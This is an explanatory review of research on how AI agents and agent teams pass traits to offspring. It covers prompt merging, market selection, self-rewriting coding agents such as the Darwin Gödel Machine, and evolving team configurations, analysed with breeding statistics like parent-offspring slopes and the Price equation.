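Even a complete record of files would give slopes only for what the files contain. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* cites a study in which automatically written AGENTS.md files did not improve agents' success rates, and files written by people improved them only slightly. If the same is true of teams, an offspring team could inherit all its parent's instructions without becoming much more successful, though the instructions might still affect habits such as checking code. The registry would therefore also need results from repeated runs of parents and offspring on the same tasks.

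## Single agents that inherit prompts or code

Several groups have run AI agents and their offspring on the same tasks, which the studies of Hugging Face didn't do. Each agent works alone here, so the results apply directly to the members of a team and only indirectly to the team. The agents inherit either a prompt or the code that surrounds their language model and handles jobs such as opening files and retrying after errors, while the base model stays the same. A team template also includes prompts and code of this kind.

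### Testing whether a child takes after its donor

*Inheritance as an Admission Test for LLM Prompt Merge Operators* (Chong, Ohsaki and Ng, 2026) studied prompts that combine two agents. The *recipient* supplies a prompt to change, and the *donor* supplies examples of its behaviour. An engineer does something similar when she asks a language model to improve one team's prompts by borrowing from a more successful team.

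The agents negotiate over a patent, a territory and a staffing decision, each of which must go entirely to one side. The two sides exchange six messages, each of which either proposes a division or accepts the current offer. If they never agree, both score zero. If they agree, each agent's score is the value it gets from the deal, as a share of the total value it places on the three items. All the agents run on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and differ only in their prompts. The twelve founding prompts are one or two sentences each and describe agents ranging from hard-liners to those that readily concede.

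To compare agents fairly, Chong and colleagues wrote eight situations in which the opponent's messages are fixed. In one of them, the agent values the patent at 50, the territory at 30 and staffing at 20. The opponent keeps offering only staffing, and the agent is about to send its last message. Accepting earns 20 points and anything else earns nothing. Each agent answered every situation 24 times in each of two separate passes. For each situation, the researchers averaged the two passes to find how often the agent claimed each of the three items and how often it accepted. These 32 frequencies make up the agent's *behaviour profile*.

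They then drew a line from the recipient's profile, r, to the donor's, d, and calculated how far along it the child's profile, c, had moved:

s = (c − r)·(d − r) / |d − r|²

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. A child that behaves like the recipient has s = 0, and one that behaves like the donor has s = 1.

This invented example uses only two frequencies. The recipient claims the patent 90 per cent of the time and accepts 10 per cent of the time, the donor does each 50 per cent of the time, and the child claims it 80 per cent of the time and accepts 40 per cent of the time. Subtracting the recipient's frequencies gives (−0.4, 0.4) for the donor and (−0.1, 0.3) for the child, so s = (0.04 + 0.12)/(0.16 + 0.16) = 0.5. The child has moved halfway towards the donor overall, although it still claims the patent nearly as often as the recipient. The halfway point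 on the line between recipient and donor is 70 and 30 per cent, and s doesn't measure how far the child is from that point.

Paraphrasing alone can make children appear to have inherited about a third of the donor's behaviour. When Chong and colleagues asked for a complete rewrite with none of the donor in it, the median child had an s of 0.30. When they also hid the donor's replies from the model doing the rewriting, the figure was 0.39. An s of about 0.3 therefore doesn't show that a request for a child that is 30 per cent donor has worked. The cause may be a transmission bias in which the model rewrites every prompt in a similar moderate style, which for many pairs lies somewhere between recipient and donor.

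Chong and colleagues therefore compare each child with a *zero-dose control*, a child made by the same method from the same pair but with a requested donor dose of zero. For a requested dose β, they measure the extra movement, Δs = s(β) − s(0).

They reject a method if a statistical test shows that Δs falls short of the dose. They accept it only if the lower bound of a one-sided 95 per cent confidence interval for Δs is at least half the dose in both the first test and a retest of the same children. Any other result leaves the method undetermined. They need this third verdict because sixteen pairs are too few to distinguish a shift of 0.30 from one of 0.15, so failing to find a shortfall does not prove that the child inherited the full dose.

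### Four ways of combining prompts

A language model carries out most of the merges. It never sees the donor's prompt, only three of the donor's replies. Chong and colleagues tried four methods on sixteen recipient-donor pairs, with these results at a requested dose of 0.30:

| Method | How it makes the child's prompt | Median s at zero dose | Median Δs | Lower bounds in the two tests | Verdict |
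|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tactic append | Summarises the donor's replies as short rules and adds them to the recipient's prompt | 0 | +0.33 | 0.21, 0.19 | Admitted |
| Constrained rewrite | Rewrites part of the prompt and keeps the rest word for word | 0 | +0.40 | 0.23, 0.21 | Admitted |
| Template append | Pastes the donor's replies into the recipient's prompt | 0 | +0.35 | 0.17, 0.11 | Undetermined |
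| Free rewrite | Writes a completely new prompt | 0.30 | +0.10 | 0.05, 0.06 | Rejected |

Extra movement (Δs) is much like a parent-offspring slope on the donor. Suppose two donors differ by 30 points in how often they accept an offer, and each contributes to a child of the same recipient. The children would differ by about 10 points on average with a Δs of 0.33, but by only 3 with free rewriting.

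In template append, the pasted replies came from three of the eight test situations, so a child could have moved towards the donor just by quoting it. The median child still moved by 0.18 on the other five situations, so quotation can't be the whole explanation. But when Chong and colleagues tested the same children again, the median over all eight situations fell from 0.35 to 0.23. Six of the sixteen pairs hardly moved while the rest moved a lot, and the weak pairs kept the lower bound low, so the result for this method was undetermined.

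Raising the dose did not increase the effect of the append methods, in which the dose sets the number of added lines. Tactic append moved children by 0.33 at both the lower dose (0.15) and the higher one. Apparently the first added rule produces most of the effect. Constrained rewriting responded more to dose, moving children by 0.15 at the lower dose and 0.40 at the higher.

The zero-dose control is weaker for the append methods than for free rewriting. Appending nothing leaves the recipient unchanged, so the control doesn't test whether adding *any* negotiating rules would have moved the child toward the donor. It might have, since paraphrasing did so without a donor. A stricter control would add rules from an unrelated third agent. Researchers who evolve computer programs use a similar control, called headless chicken crossover, which replaces one parent with a random individual.

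Popular systems for evolving prompts, such as PromptBreeder and EvoPrompt, also write complete new prompts. Chong and colleagues warn that if these systems transmit behaviour as poorly as free rewriting does, children do not reliably inherit the behaviour of the selected parents. But these systems work from the parents' actual text, which may transmit more than three sample replies do.

### Why a rising average does not prove inheritance

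Chong and colleagues next put three of the methods, leaving out constrained rewriting, into an evolving population of twelve agents. In each generation, the agents play against each other, two children join, and two agents leave. Low-ranked agents are the most likely to leave. Recipients are chosen at random, while donors tend to be high-ranked. An agent's score against its current rivals depends on how good those rivals are, so the researchers measure progress separately against six of the founders, which never change.

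Let θ be an agent's score against those six, and let k of the N agents be replaced in each generation. The expected change in the population's average is then approximately

Δθ̄ = (k/N) × [E(τ(θ_d − θ_r)) + μ − 2/(N + 1) × Cov(rank, θ)]

The E term is the contribution of inheritance, where τ is the share of the difference between donor and recipient that the child inherits. μ is the average effect of the merge itself, such as the effect of paraphrasing. The covariance term is the effect of elimination. It raises the average because the best agent has rank 1, so the covariance between rank and score is negative.

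If the twelve agents' scores are evenly spaced from 0.54 to 0.76 and the ranking is accurate, the covariance is −0.238. Elimination then adds (2/12) × (2/13) × 0.238, or about 0.006, to the average score each generation, even if τ and μ are both zero. The average can therefore rise for many generations while children inherit nothing from their donors. Earnshaw-Whyte's model of surviving parents behaves the same way.

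Elimination has a ceiling, however. If it removed everyone except copies of the best founder, the average would equal that founder's score and could rise no further. Chong and colleagues therefore count a run as progress only if its final average beats the best founder, whose score was 0.771. They ran each method three times for 40 generations:

| Method | Average score at start and end | Runs that beat the best founder | Child's average gain over its recipient | Median Δs for sampled children |
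|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tactic append | 0.65 to 0.850 | 3 of 3 | +0.028 | +0.19 |
| Template append | 0.65 to 0.835 | 3 of 3 | +0.011 | +0.17 |
| Free rewrite | 0.66 to 0.738 | 0 of 3 | −0.001 | 0.00 |

Free rewriting raised the average by about eight points, but only through elimination. Its children were no better than their recipients and no closer to their donors than the control. The average rose under all three methods, so judging by it alone would have led to the mistaken conclusion that all three worked.

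The best founder's score in a single run is also usually too high, because it is the highest of twelve noisy scores, each based on only six matches. It ranged from 0.737 to 0.880 between runs of the same twelve prompts. Chong and colleagues pooled all nine runs, which gave 54 matches per founder, and then set the threshold at 0.771.

Random changes to prompts could produce a better agent that then survives, so beating the best founder doesn't prove inheritance by itself. Sampling children from the runs and repeating the zero-dose comparison, as in the last column of the table, gives more direct evidence of inheritance.

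The append methods also reduced the variation that selection needs. By generation 40, between five and ten of the twelve agents in each run were copies of another agent, compared with one to three under free rewriting.

These results come from one language model playing one negotiation game, with three runs per method. For teams, they suggest that an operator who wants to transfer a good habit should add explicit rules to the existing prompts instead of having new ones written. The agents had no teammates, so the results don't show whether a habit that depends on two members, such as a coder and a reviewer, would transfer this way.

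### Selecting prompts in a simulated market

Breeders can infer inheritance from the response to selection, as with Wade's beetles. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) does this with populations of twenty agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. In each of 25 rounds, every agent receives the same problem, which involves multiplying five-digit numbers. Agents start with 1,000 units of currency and earn 100 for each answer.

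In one market, a wrong answer costs 500 units. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but every *token* (a word or piece of a word) that the agent writes costs 1 unit. A typical founder writes 309 tokens per problem, so in the second market it loses 209 units a round and goes bankrupt in the fifth round. A new agent replaces each bankrupt one, using a rewritten version of the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors. Neither the agents nor the model that rewrites the prompts is told what the market rewards.

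In a neutral population, two randomly chosen agents leave each round, and rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents replace them. Any trend there must come from the rewriting or from chance. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each condition ten times:

| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per problem, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost money | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
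| Tokens cost money | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

Accuracy rose by 57 points in the market that fines errors, but it also rose by 29 points in the neutral population, which had no selection. The neutral rise probably occurred because the model tends to write longer and more careful prompts. It was not statistically significant with only ten runs, but it is too large to ignore. Subtracting it leaves 27 points attributable to selection. Selection may have contributed more, because the market replaced only 0.74 agents per round, compared with 2 in the neutral population, so rewriting had less chance to change the market's prompts.

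In the market that charged for tokens, replacement was about as frequent as in the neutral population, but final accuracy was 57 points lower. Transmission bias raised accuracy in that market, but selection lowered it by more.

Elimination could still explain some of the response. The market that fined errors replaced only about 19 agents in a typical run, so some founders may have survived to the end. The market that charged for tokens provides better evidence of inheritance. In eight of its ten runs, every agent in the final population descended from a single founder. At least 19 of the 20 agents must then have had rewritten prompts, and those prompts still contained instructions such as "You are a silent calculator". But bankruptcy also removed wordy children, so the final populations can't show how closely an average child resembled its parent. Pilgrim and colleagues have published their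 prompts and transcripts, so someone could calculate a parent-offspring slope.

Complete rewriting transmitted behaviour in the market but not in the negotiation game, because the two studies differ in whose behaviour the child was supposed to inherit. In the market, the model rewrites the parent's own prompt, so the parent corresponds to the recipient in the negotiation game. Chong and colleagues tested what a child takes from the donor. Their zero-dose rewrites stayed closer to the recipient than to the donor, which is consistent with a paraphrase that keeps much of the original behaviour.

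Selection also lowered accuracy, which had no price in the market that charged for tokens. That market did not reward wrong answers, but agents that wrote less were less accurate (the correlation between tokens and accuracy across all 1,751 agents was 0.82). An operator who copies the cheapest agent teams could lose careful checking in the same way, and the loss would be as heritable as the saving.

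### Agents that rewrite their own code

Code can pass on small changes exactly. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) built tiny language models that write out a program, which trains the next model. In three successive generations, 14, 15 and 14 of 20 offspring programs were exact copies of their parent. In a related lineage, all 20 children of a model with a harmless mutation inherited it, as did all 20 offspring of one of those children.

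Most work on inherited code uses much larger models and leaves them unchanged. *Gödel machines* are theoretical AI systems that rewrite themselves only after proving that the change will help. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) replaces the proof with a test. Its system begins with one coding agent, which edits its own code to produce a child. If the child works, the system scores it on a programming benchmark and can then add it to an archive of possible parents. Agents with high scores and few children are the most likely to reproduce.

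In *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026), Rong He analysed the public logs and found a parent-offspring slope of 0.65 for scores on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software faults. When one agent scored ten points higher than another, its children scored about 6.5 points higher on average. This may be the closest anyone has come to publishing a heritability estimate for AI agents, but it describes single agents and rests on only about 39 parent-child pairs. It also leaves out the roughly half of attempts that produced no working child.

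Luck in the parents' scores probably explains part of why the slope is 0.65 rather than 1. A slope of 0.65 means that the child's gain over its parent shrinks by 0.35 points for each extra point in the parent's score. When the analysis measured the parent's quality on one half of the tasks and the child's gain on the other half, the slope of the gain was only −0.15, with a confidence interval that included zero (−0.35 to +0.02).

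The best score in the archive rose from 20 to 50 per cent. These gains must have accumulated over several generations, which requires children to inherit them. The rise can't have come from eliminating weaker founders, because there was only one founder. A single lucky edit is also an unlikely explanation, because the changes from parent to child had a standard deviation of about 7 points, and a rise of 30 would be more than four times that.

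The edits raised the score by only 1.1 points on average, and a typical edit fixed about seven tasks and broke about six. In He's simulations, edits with an average effect of zero produced a best score of about 51 per cent when combined with the system's rules for choosing parents. The simulations used noise and spread taken from the same runs, so they show only that selection among random edits could explain the result. A run without an archive supports this explanation. In that run, each new working agent replaced its parent whatever its score, and none scored above 23.3 per cent in 80 attempts.

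The edits also did not reliably fix the problems that prompted them. Before most edits, the system shows a model one of the parent's failures, chosen at random. Of 145 such edits, 12 fixed the failure shown. About 16 would have done so if the edits had been equally likely to fix that failure and any other. In separate experiments, some smaller models repaired the failures they were shown more often than other failures, so feedback can direct an edit. But in the Darwin Gödel Machine, improvement seems to have depended more on selection and inheritance than on well-targeted edits.

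### Why a good agent can have disappointing descendants

Agents in these systems both solve programming tasks and edit their own code, and an agent that is good at one may not be good at the other. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, examined two earlier systems on two benchmarks. The scores those systems used to choose parents had correlations of only 0.27 to 0.44 with the long-run success of each agent's descendants.

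The Huxley-Gödel Machine instead rates an agent by its *clade*, the agent and all its descendants. It divides the total number of tests they have passed by the total number they have taken. Suppose agent X passes 30 of 60 tests and each of its three children passes 20 of 60, while agent Y passes 24 of 60 and each of its three children passes 33 of 60. Then X gets 90/240 = 0.38 and Y gets 123/240 = 0.51, so Y is the better choice of parent despite its own lower score.

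This estimate had correlations of 0.78 and 0.63 with descendants' success on the two benchmarks. It has an advantage because it uses the descendants' own results. Animal breeders similarly judge a bull by his daughters' milk, which takes longer but gives better information. On SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of the benchmark, the method found a more accurate agent than the Darwin Gödel Machine did, with 2.38 times less computing time.

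These low correlations are compatible with a slope of 0.65. The slope compares agents with their immediate children, while Wang and colleagues looked at whole lineages. Resemblance can fade over generations, as it did for the team templates that drifted halfway back to standard practice. High-scoring parents also pass on much of their lead, but He's analysis showed no sign that they make better edits, so they don't necessarily add to it.

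A child agent's success depends on the particular edit to its code as well as on its parent. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026) predicted a child's success from its parent's success rate and a numerical summary of the proposed code change. Across the 96 edits used to fit the prediction, success rose with the parent's rate, but the full prediction ranked children only moderately well, with rank correlations between 0.18 and 0.34. With GPT-4o on one benchmark, choosing edits by the full prediction led to an agent that solved 87.0 per cent of new tasks, against 84.2 per cent when only the parent's rate was used. Choosing parents as the Huxley-Gödel Machine does led to 85.1 per cent, but with twelve runs of each method, the difference from the full prediction's result is too small to show which is better.

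An agent can also borrow from outside its own lineage. In *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an agent edits itself after studying one failure, its own record on several tasks, or another lineage's attempt at the same task. In the last case, the agent tries to work out what the other did differently and build that into its own code, rather than copying the other's code. With all three kinds of edit, an agent on a fixed base model improved from 50.8 to 93.3 per cent on Polyglot, a benchmark of exercises in several programming languages. The gain is large, but it doesn't show that children acquired the traits they were meant to borrow. A zero-dose comparison, in which the same agent edits itself without using the other lineage's attempt, would help test this.

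### Inheriting the ability to produce good offspring

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed procedure turns failures into instructions for the next edit. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made this procedure part of the code that agents can rewrite. A *hyperagent* contains one part that does the task and another that produces new agents, and both can change.

Zhang and colleagues measured an agent's skill at producing offspring separately from its skill at the task. They let an agent produce up to 50 new agents, keeping the part that makes new agents fixed, and recorded how much the best of them improved on the starting agent. The test task was grading mathematics, and the agents had evolved on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots. Agents from the Darwin Gödel Machine produced almost no improvement, even after people had adapted it to the earlier tasks. Hyperagents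 produced a large improvement, and nearly all of it came from the part that makes new agents.

Skill at producing offspring can therefore carry over to a new task. However, a simple inherited habit of checking the output format could account for some of the gain, because the initial grading agent scored zero for giving answers in the wrong format.

*Predict Before You Modify* (2026) describes a way to improve hyperagents' offspring by predicting the effect of a change before making it. With this method, the offspring's median success rate on ten preliminary tasks rose from 17.0 to 29.5 per cent. Having hyperagents revise every draft once instead raised it to 29.25 per cent, and combining prediction with revision raised it to 36.5 per cent. In terms of the Price equation, such methods can increase E(ΔZ), the average change from parent to offspring, without making better parents more likely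 to have better offspring.

To compare two agents' editing skill fairly, both have to start from the same code. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) describes a trial in which an agent found by automated search and one designed by people each tried three times to improve the same starting agent. The results, 0.780 and 0.782, were too close to show which agent was the better editor. Repeated selection on one benchmark can produce agents that are good mainly at that benchmark. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) gives this risk as one reason to look for ways of choosing changes without task scores.

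Operators of agent teams can avoid some of these complications by having the same person or agent edit every template. A team's offspring then don't depend on how well it edits itself, so they should be easier to predict from its own performance. But a fixed editor may struggle as the templates change. When the initial agent edited every descendant in the Darwin Gödel Machine, the share of attempts on SWE-bench that produced a working agent fell from 42 per cent in the first half of the run to 23 per cent in the second, whereas the share rose from 43 to 55 per cent when agents edited themselves.

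## Evolving Agent Teams: one lineage of more than a hundred team configurations

Records of whole teams changing over many generations are rarer than records of single agents. Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) observe in the survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* that most multi-agent systems can't use a diagnosis of what went wrong to change their own structure. Cao and colleagues built one that can, and its run produced more than 100 versions of a team. The team with the Disciplinarian was the second, and the steps they describe show what later teams kept from earlier ones.

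### How the supervisor redesigns a team

The task in this run was to write a fast kernel for the language model DeepSeek-V3. The score was the kernel's speed divided by that of FlashInfer, an expert-written library. Agents working alone reached at most about half of FlashInfer's speed.

The supervisor is itself a coding agent and starts without predefined roles. It steps in at regular intervals and when a team finishes its run. It reads what the team did, looks for the reason progress stopped, and designs the next version's roles, coordination and knowledge management.

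Every version inherits the file system, which holds the code, the shared lessons, the testing tools, each team's own reports and the supervisor's reasons for each redesign. A later team therefore inherits both the roles and rules that the supervisor chose to keep and everything saved in the file system.

### What survived from one version to the next

Version 1 (V1) was a single agent, and its kernel scored 0.15. V2 added the Disciplinarian and the shared document of discoveries, LEARNINGS.md. The score fell to 0.065, but V2 produced the first correct kernel to use WGMMA, a fast and difficult instruction for multiplying matrices. An operator who always copied the higher-scoring team would have gone back to V1 and lost the use of WGMMA, which later gains depended on.

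The kernel contains two matrix multiplications, and V3, V4 and V5 each failed to make WGMMA work for the second one, for the same reason. V5 could start a pair of agents but never did, so for V6 the supervisor started two itself and put them on separate branches of the code. One could work only on the second multiplication and the other only on the main kernel. The first agent failed, but the second made 12 commits that raised the score from 0.34 to 0.49.

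V4 had recommended a method that would later work, but the recommendation was in its own report and not in the shared lessons, and V5, V6 and V7 ignored it. The supervisor then gave V8 a Knowledge Integrator, which combined the findings of all earlier agents in a file called SYNTHESIS.md, and ordered every later team to read it. V8 raised the score only from 0.50 to 0.51, but it got the recommended method to pass a standalone test, and V9 built the method into the kernel. The next team was a single agent again, with orders to measure where the kernel spent its time before changing anything. It improved the score by 32 per cent.

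V4's recommendation had passed intact to three later teams without affecting their behaviour. Comparing the files would have shown it as inherited from the start. A team's behaviour depended more on whether it was told to read the file than on whether the file was there.

Mistakes can pass down in the same way. V6's first agent concluded that the second multiplication was a dead end, but V8 got it to work by another method. One role the supervisor invented in its runs, the "Dead-End Revisitor", checks abandoned ideas against the current kernel.

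Cao and colleagues describe only a few versions in detail. Their appendix lists more than 20 roles by category but not by version, so this table relies mainly on the steps above.

| Role, rule or document | First recorded | Later history |
|---|---|---|
| Disciplinarian | V2 | Not one of V6's two roles, and absent from the one-agent team after V9 |
| One change per commit | V2 | No later record |
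| Measuring before changing code | Not done in V1 | One of the rules a Disciplinarian enforces; later an order to the single agent after V9 |
| Permission to start a pair of agents | V5 | Replaced in V6 by two agents that the supervisor started |
| Separate branches | V6 | Gone by the team after V9 |
| Knowledge Integrator | V8 | Gone by the team after V9 |
| LEARNINGS.md | V2 | Kept |
| V4's report | V4 | Kept, but without effect until V8 |
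| SYNTHESIS.md | V8 | Kept, and required reading |
| Kernel code | V1 | Kept in the file system, with changes by later versions |

Documents and code lasted, while most roles disappeared once the problem they addressed had changed. The table probably understates how long roles usually last, because its steps illustrate redesigns. But another run, in which the task was to make a large language model run faster on a laptop, had a similar pattern. The supervisor changed the team from one agent to three and then to two, and redivided the work six times, for example by type of file, by bottleneck and by stage of processing.

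A rule can also outlast the team that made it if it becomes part of the tests. In a run on AMD hardware, one team noticed that the evaluation missed a certain kind of bug, so the team added a check that every later kernel had to pass to be submitted. Later teams could not overlook this check as they could a recommendation in a report.

### Inherited organisation and inherited code

A team's score in these runs is the score of its code, and most of that code may come from earlier teams. If S_v is the score that version v reaches and g_v is what it adds, then

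S_v = S_{v−1} + g_v

The published steps include three pairs of successive scores: 0.15 and 0.065, 0.34 and 0.49, and 0.50 and 0.51. A line fitted to these pairs has a slope of about 1.3, but this is not a reliable measure of inheritance because the later teams started with much better code. Even if each team's contribution were random and unrelated to its organisation, a version that started from a score of 0.50 would usually finish above one that started from 0.15.

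Looking only at what each team added would not solve the problem. V6 added 0.15 and V8 only 0.01, yet V8 made the discovery that V9 and its successors used. A team's contribution also depends on what its predecessors left to improve, so a poorly organised team can add a lot if it inherits a kernel with many faults that are easy to fix.

A better test gives different teams the same code, as Cao and colleagues did with the laptop program. After one run had made it about 3.2 times as fast, they gave the result to a new evolving team and to a single agent. When each had spent $200, the team had made the program a further 5.6 per cent faster and the single agent 4.7 per cent, averaged over three workloads. Almost all of both programs' speed came from the starting code. The team went on to reach 8.3 per cent within the same 20 hours, after spending $509.

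Organisation may matter more when there is more left to improve. In the AMD run, an evolving team and a single agent started from the same kernel, which was about as fast as the production kernel. After $300 of spending, the team's kernel was 2.13 times as fast as the production kernel and the single agent's was 1.65 times as fast. The starting code can't explain this difference. But earlier versions of the team passed code and notes to later ones, so the comparison measures the whole redesign process rather than any one configuration. Each side also ran only once.

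A comparison with a fixed team has similar limits. The fixed team, which had a planner, a hardware researcher, an implementer and a profiler, reached 0.31 on the DeepSeek-V3 kernel, against 0.74 for the evolving system. (The paper's introduction instead gives the fixed team's result as 55 per cent.) Cao and colleagues attribute the gap to the evolution of the team. But the fixed team ran once, while 0.74 is the better of two runs, and the two systems used different versions of Claude Opus. The evolving system also had its growing store of lessons, so the gap reflects both redesign and accumulated knowledge.

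The fixed team did have an organisational weakness that copies would probably inherit. The team lost much of its time to a bug in how the code arranged data in memory. The hardware researcher knew the required arrangement and the implementer had the code, but they only exchanged messages about it. No agent opened the code to check, although all of them could. Cao and colleagues trace this to the role descriptions, which led agents to answer questions instead of inspecting each other's work. Another team with the same four descriptions might well make the same mistake on different code.

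### Why this lineage gives no heritability

Each run has only one parent team at a time, so var(Z) is zero and the parent-offspring slope is undefined. One could treat successive versions as separate families, but any trait that rises steadily over a run would then appear heritable.

Every version has exactly one successor, so every team's relative fitness is 1 and the selection term in the Price equation, Cov(Ω, Z), is zero. All of the improvement is therefore in the transmission term. The supervisor acts as a very effective transmission bias because it edits each team to fix apparent faults.

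Deliberate correction of this kind could even lower the slope in a population of teams. Suppose one team checks 20 per cent of its code changes and another checks 60 per cent. A supervisor leaves the better team as it is but redesigns the other so that it checks 50 per cent. The parents differ by 40 percentage points and their offspring by 10, so the slope is 0.25. The offspring are better on average but have inherited only a quarter of the difference between their parents.

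A team's parent is also unclear. V8 directly followed V7 but tested a method from V4. Every team can read the whole file system, so any earlier team can influence any later one. Outside work also enters the lineage. In a run on Nvidia's B200 chip, the first version adapted existing kernels that already ran at 1.96 times the speed of the comparison kernel. The base model also changed after the fifth version, from Claude Opus 5.5 to Claude Sonnet 5.5.

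Repeating the whole process adds little evidence. Cao and colleagues ran each of their main settings twice and reported the better result, which is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean if results are normally distributed between runs. In one comparison they give both scores, 0.721 and 0.685, and both runs ended with kernels that used WGMMA for both multiplications. Two rival systems settled on easier instructions in both of their runs. This suggests the supervisor's approach reliably leads to a certain kind of kernel. It doesn't show that the supervisor's teams inherited anything from each other, because the supervisor's own instructions stayed the same throughout.

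A slope would require several templates at once, each with offspring made by the same editing procedure.

### Other systems that copy or revise agents and teams

Several other systems copy agents or revise teams, and some compare the old version with the new. *EvoAgent* (Yuan, Song and colleagues, 2025) turns one agent into a group of specialists. *EvoChamber* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) keeps a pool of agents and draws a team from it for each task. *Evolve as a Team* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents Meta-Team, a system in which a team revises itself after each task. *Evolve Together, Fall into Place* (Hwang, Choi and Lee, 2026) uses AGORA, an extension of Meta-Team, to study how relations between members affect a team's evolution.

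| System | What it copies | What it alters | How it compares old and new |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoAgent | One agent's settings, such as its role, skills and prompt | The same settings | A language model checks whether the new agent has inherited its parents' characteristics but still differs from them |
| EvoChamber | A successful agent and its whole memory | The agent's persona | It compares agents' skill profiles to find duplicates |
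| Meta-Team | The whole team, after each task | Prompts, skills, notes on teammates, shared rules and membership | Its developers compare the scores of the starting and evolved teams |
| AGORA | The whole team, after each batch of tasks | Much the same as Meta-Team, with a choice of ways for agents to learn | The current and revised teams solve the same 20 problems |

None of these comparisons measures how far differences between parent teams reappear in their offspring. EvoAgent comes closest, because it compares children with their parents, but it uses the comparison to discard children that are too similar or too different. In one example, it discards a new "hotel agent" for duplicating an existing "accommodation agent". Resemblance measured only among the surviving children would therefore reflect the filter more than inheritance.

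EvoAgent also passes on unfinished work. After each round, a language model combines the new agents' answers with the answer from the round before. As with the GPU kernels, a good final answer may depend heavily on an earlier answer.

### Copying the members of successful teams

EvoChamber starts with 20 identical agents. For each task it picks a team of three: the agent with the best record on that type of task, a partner that complements it, and a less experienced agent. All three get the same credit for the team's result. Every ten tasks, the system copies agents whose average reward is in the top tenth and removes those that have done badly for a long time.

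This is first-kind selection, because a successful team leaves copies of its members but no offspring team. The system keeps one record of teamwork, the average reward of each pair of agents on each type of task, and it favors partners with a good shared record. This preference is fairly weak, since a shared record that is 0.4 higher counts only as much as an individual record that is 0.12 higher. A copied agent inherits its parent's knowledge but gets a new identity, so it apparently has to build up a record with its parent's partners from zero.

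Agents in EvoChamber also learn from agents that aren't their parents. When a team fails or its members disagree, they discuss what happened, and the system sends the lessons to agents with below-median records on that type of task. Zhang and colleagues found that removing this exchange reduced accuracy on a series of 600 tasks from 87.1 to 76.3 per cent, far more than removing either of two other features did. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from borrowing rather than descent. Borrowing can hide the advantage of any one lineage, as it can among companies.

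The agents specialized to a similar degree in three runs with different task orders, but a different agent became the main specialist in hard mathematics each time. All 20 agents started out the same, so an agent's speciality depended on its history. The rules for choosing teams probably explain why the agents specialized at all.

### Testing revised teams on new tasks

Meta-Team makes it easier to separate a team's organisation from its work product. Hao and colleagues let a team revise itself on about 20 tasks, froze its files and tested it on different tasks, so the evolved team could not inherit partial answers. The contents of its files raised its average score across nine sets of tasks to 62.7, compared with 56.1 for the same team without any revision.

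These files record lessons as well as how the team is organised. In one example, a team had to find which book somebody had read most slowly. The agent that searched the web supplied estimated word counts without saying so, and the planner treated them as exact. The two agents found the mistake when they compared their messages afterwards. The planner then added a rule to the team's shared instructions that any value looked up online must include its source and a level of confidence. Each later version keeps this rule unless the team changes it.

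Revisions to individual agents contributed more than revisions to the team as a whole. On a set of software tasks, the evolved team scored 53.9. The score was 48.5 without revisions to individual agents' prompts and skills, 50.7 without notes on teammates, and 51.9 without changes to membership and shared rules. On a set of research tasks, leaving out the revisions to individual agents again had the largest effect. Most of those revisions add to a prompt, and in the negotiation experiments by Chong and colleagues, additions transmitted behaviour better than complete rewriting.

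Hao and colleagues compare the evolved team's score with that of its distant ancestor. The difference doesn't measure how closely each version resembled the one before, because a team could reach the same score by keeping its roles and adding rules or by replacing everything.

### A rule for undoing revisions

AGORA does test successive versions against each other. After each batch of tasks, the members propose changes to the team's roles, prompts and shared rules. Depending on the condition, they may decide through mutual review or leave the decision to a chair. The current and revised teams then solve the same 20 problems, which aren't used in training or the final test. The system undoes the revision only if the revised team does clearly worse.

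Hwang and colleagues chose a loose threshold because rerunning the same team changes the outcome of about a third of the problems, so a strict test would rarely detect real harm. For example, when the current team solves 10 problems, the revision is undone only if the new team solves 8 or fewer.

Some errors are unavoidable with so few problems. If each problem is an independent trial and the current team has just solved 10, a revision that leaves the success rate at 50 per cent has a 25 per cent chance of being undone, and one that lowers it to 40 per cent has a 40 per cent chance of being kept.

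The rule also affects any later attempt to measure inheritance, because undoing a revision leaves an exact copy of the parent and removes the worst offspring from the record. A fair comparison would have to include the rejected teams.

If the logs include those teams, they may contain the best existing data for estimating a parent-offspring slope. Each test scores a parent team and its revised offspring on the same problems. Hwang and colleagues crossed three mixes of weak and strong models with four sets of relations between members, three ways of learning and three sets of tasks. Two of the ways of learning run for four rounds and the other runs for one. If every round tested a revision, there are 12 × 3 × (4 + 4 + 1) = 324 parent-offspring pairs.

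A slope calculated from all 324 pairs would be hard to interpret because the teams differ in their base models. On GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web research, unevolved teams scored 48.3 when only the web-search agent had the strong model, and at most 28.3 when only one of the other agents had it. Offspring that keep their parents' models would therefore tend to score like their parents even if they inherited nothing else. Comparing teams with the same models on the same tasks would avoid this problem, but would leave only 36 pairs in each group, many of them successive steps in the same lineage.

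The scores are also noisy. If a third of outcomes change between two runs of the same team, its score on 20 problems varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 1.8 problems, or 9 percentage points. If the teams' true success rates had the same standard deviation, the expected slope would be only 0.5 even with perfect copying.

### Pools of whole teams

EvoMAS comes closer to a population of competing teams. According to *Evolutionary Generation of Multi-Agent Systems*, it selects team configurations from a pool, mutates and combines them using records of their performance, and updates the pool. In *EvoMAS* (2026), the parts that can change are the agents' roles, prompts and models, and who communicates with whom. EvoMAS therefore has the variation among whole teams that the lineage of GPU programmers lacked. Its reported results concern task performance and reliability, including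 a gain of 10.5 points over EvoAgent on a set of reasoning tasks.

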